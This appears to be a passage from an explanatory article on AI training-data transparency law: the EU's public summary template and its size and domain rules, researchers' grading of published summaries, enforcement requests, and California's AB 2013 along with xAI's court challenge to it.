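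A summary of Olmo 3's pretraining data would need different details for different sources. For the web pages from Common Crawl, it would need only the name, a link and an explanation of how the developers selected pages. For the academic PDFs, which the Allen Institute's own crawler collected, it would have to describe the crawler and list the main websites. It might not have to name FineMath, the collection of maths pages, because a public dataset is "large" only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and FineMath's 152 billion tokens are just under 3% of the mix's 5.1 trillion tokens of public text.

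A developer can therefore disclose much less about a web page by taking it from Common Crawl than by collecting it directly. But Common Crawl has a public index, so site owners can look up their own pages if they know which snapshots the developer used.

#### Human work, machine-made labels and simulators

The template puts labels that a developer pays people to write under "other sources", together with scanned books and anything else collected offline. It has no fields for how many people did the work, where they live or what they earned. Crowdsourcing and direct collection, the methods that involve contributors most directly, share this heading, which has no specific questions.

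The template's heading for synthetic data covers training on the output of another AI model, including distillation. It excludes using AI to clean or enrich data, such as captioning real photographs with a model. Hutiri and colleagues' audit of voice datasets counted machine-made transcripts as synthetic annotations, but the template would probably treat them as enrichment. Simulated street scenes like SYNTHIA's presumably belong under "other sources", because a graphics program made them. A public synthetic dataset such as FinePhrase counts as a public dataset. A developer could therefore truthfully answer "no" to the question about synthetic data after training on a lot of machine-made material.

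For data that does count, the rule could help settle disputes about distillation. A company that trained a model on Claude's answers and released that model in the EU would have to name Claude.

#### User data and licensed data

*User data* is what people type, upload or do while using the developer's own products, which may include email and social media as well as chatbots. The company already has this data, so it doesn't need to scrape it. The users are not a crowd in the usual sense, and neither are most of the people whose chats make up WildChat. The closest match to user data is what Hutiri and colleagues call "internal" proprietary data.

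*Licensed data* is material that a developer pays to use, such as a publisher's archive. Developers have to disclose the least about this kind of data because, as the European Commission explains, the rights holders signed the contract and already know about it. This reasoning works for a novelist who licenses her own books, but less well for people who are not parties to the deal. Reddit, for example, licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI in 2024. A developer that gets a post through such a deal need only say in its summary that it has licensed text, but it may have to list Reddit as a source if its own crawler copies the same post.

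#### Sizes, domains and fines

Developers report the amount of each type of data by choosing one of three bands.

| Type | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The bands are so wide that Phi-1, with about 7 billion tokens, and Olmo 3, with about 6 trillion, both fall in the middle one for text. Developers also don't have to disclose the proportions of their sources, so a reader can't tell whether synthetic text makes up 1% of the training data or 90%.

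The rule on domains is much more demanding. Developers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. For a crawl as broad as Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot, which covered 33.1 million domains, the list would have 3.3 million names. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The list does not identify individual pages or works. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rights holders' enquiries about sites that are not on the list.

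A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, can check whether a summary is complete, but it will not check the training data work by work.

### How informative the summaries are

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. It splits the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and, separately, its contact details. An evaluator scores each check as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), and more important checks carry more weight. The method leaves out checks that don't apply to a model, but it treats optional fields as compulsory.

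The scores produce two grades from A+ to F. *Transparency* measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. *Usefulness* measures whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. One researcher scored each summary, and another checked the result rather than scoring it independently. Outsiders can't compare a summary with the training data, so a developer could get a high grade for a neat and detailed summary that was untrue.

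#### A good summary and a poor one

In January 2026, the researchers found only four summaries, none from a leading commercial developer. They also graded a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The table compares Phi-4's transparency scores with those of Apertus, an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative.

| Part of the summary | Apertus | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 87% | 87% |
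| General information | 75% | 71% |
| Public datasets | 100% | 4% |
| Private datasets | 100% | 54% |
| Scraped data | 100% | 0% |
| User data | 100% | 0% |
| Synthetic data and other sources | 100% | 9% |
| Data processing | 100% | 52% |
| Overall transparency | 93% (A) | 33% (D) |
| Overall usefulness | 97% (A+) | 25% (F) |

The Swiss team and Microsoft did about equally well on format and general information, but very differently on where the data came from. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. Microsoft's document had no section on user data. When asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

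The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, which has until August 2027 to publish a summary because it released Phi-4 in December 2024. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft had intended the document to be such a summary. High grades can also mislead. Bria AI got a B+ for transparency and an A for usefulness, but it had trained its model only on licensed data, for which the template requires very little disclosure.

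#### The count in December 2026

*GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page that the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin keeps up to date, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026. The lab had graded 64 of them.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

The six summaries with an A or A+ for transparency all came from European developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Aleph Alpha. Summaries for the best-known commercial models scored in the middle or lower. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+.

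The group also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but couldn't find one for, including 14 from Google and 6 from Anthropic. The true number could be lower, because some of these models may be variants covered by another model's summary. OpenAI, for instance, has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The number could also be higher, because the list includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, two large Chinese developers that have no summaries on the page either.

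The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes the specific omissions behind the low grades for usefulness. In August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although this is the most detailed requirement in the template. Most developers said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshots, so site owners could not look up their pages. Some wording was too vague to act on, such as a statement that Microsoft "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content. Many summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

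### Trade secrets and enforcement

Developers' main argument against detailed disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. The argument has some merit, because Olmo 3's developers had to train many small models to find good proportions for their sources, and a competitor who knew those proportions would avoid that expense. The Commission accepted this point when it wrote the template, which leaves out the proportions and details of how developers filter their data.

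The argument is weaker for a list of websites, since a competitor could guess many of the names and would still not know how to filter the pages. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep their training data secret. One of the EU rule's stated purposes is to help rights holders enforce their rights, so the fear of being sued is a poor argument against it. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were also delaying, each waiting for another to publish the first complete summary.

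In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reply that if small teams of researchers can write good summaries, well-funded companies can too. This shows that the work is manageable, but it doesn't fully answer the point about secrecy, because open-source teams often publish their data anyway and have less to lose.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received one. Some of the questions were about security, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler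 leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked over 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. It had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored earlier informal questions. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

These requests ask for information and do not establish that anyone has broken the law. The number of known summaries rose from 39 in early August to 80 four months later. New models account for part of the increase, but Microsoft also published summaries well before the 2027 deadline for several older ones, including phi-1 from 2023. In August, the AI Accountability Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found some from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek.

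### California's law

California's AB 2013, also called the Training Data Transparency Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve points. Among them are:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and when the developer collected the data;
- the types of data and roughly how much there is;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
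- whether the developer bought or licensed any of it;
- how the developer cleaned or changed it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The list overlaps with the EU template, but California has no standard form and does not require a list of websites. The act also sets no fine of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wonders whether xAI trained its model Grok on her drawings. She might learn from a summary the source of a dataset and when xAI collected it, but the law doesn't entitle her to a searchable list of works.

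The first disclosures were brief and general. According to Orr, OpenAI listed publicly available internet sources, datasets licensed from third parties, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. This list would fit almost any large language model. Copyright holders can't use it to find out whether OpenAI used their work, and readers can't use it to compare how different models' data might affect particular groups of people.

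Orr argues that longer lists would not solve the problem, because they show what a dataset contains but not why. Developers don't explain, for example, how their crawlers prioritise pages, although this can favour older, well-connected sites in English. The reasons behind a filter or a ranking often matter more than the name of a source, but people also need the names. A photographer who wants to object to the use of her pictures first has to find out whether a developer has them.

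xAI has challenged the law in court. It argues that the summary would force it to give up trade secrets, in violation of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment, which protects private property. It also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, and xAI appealed. California's reply is that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in informing the public, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, Popular AI reports.
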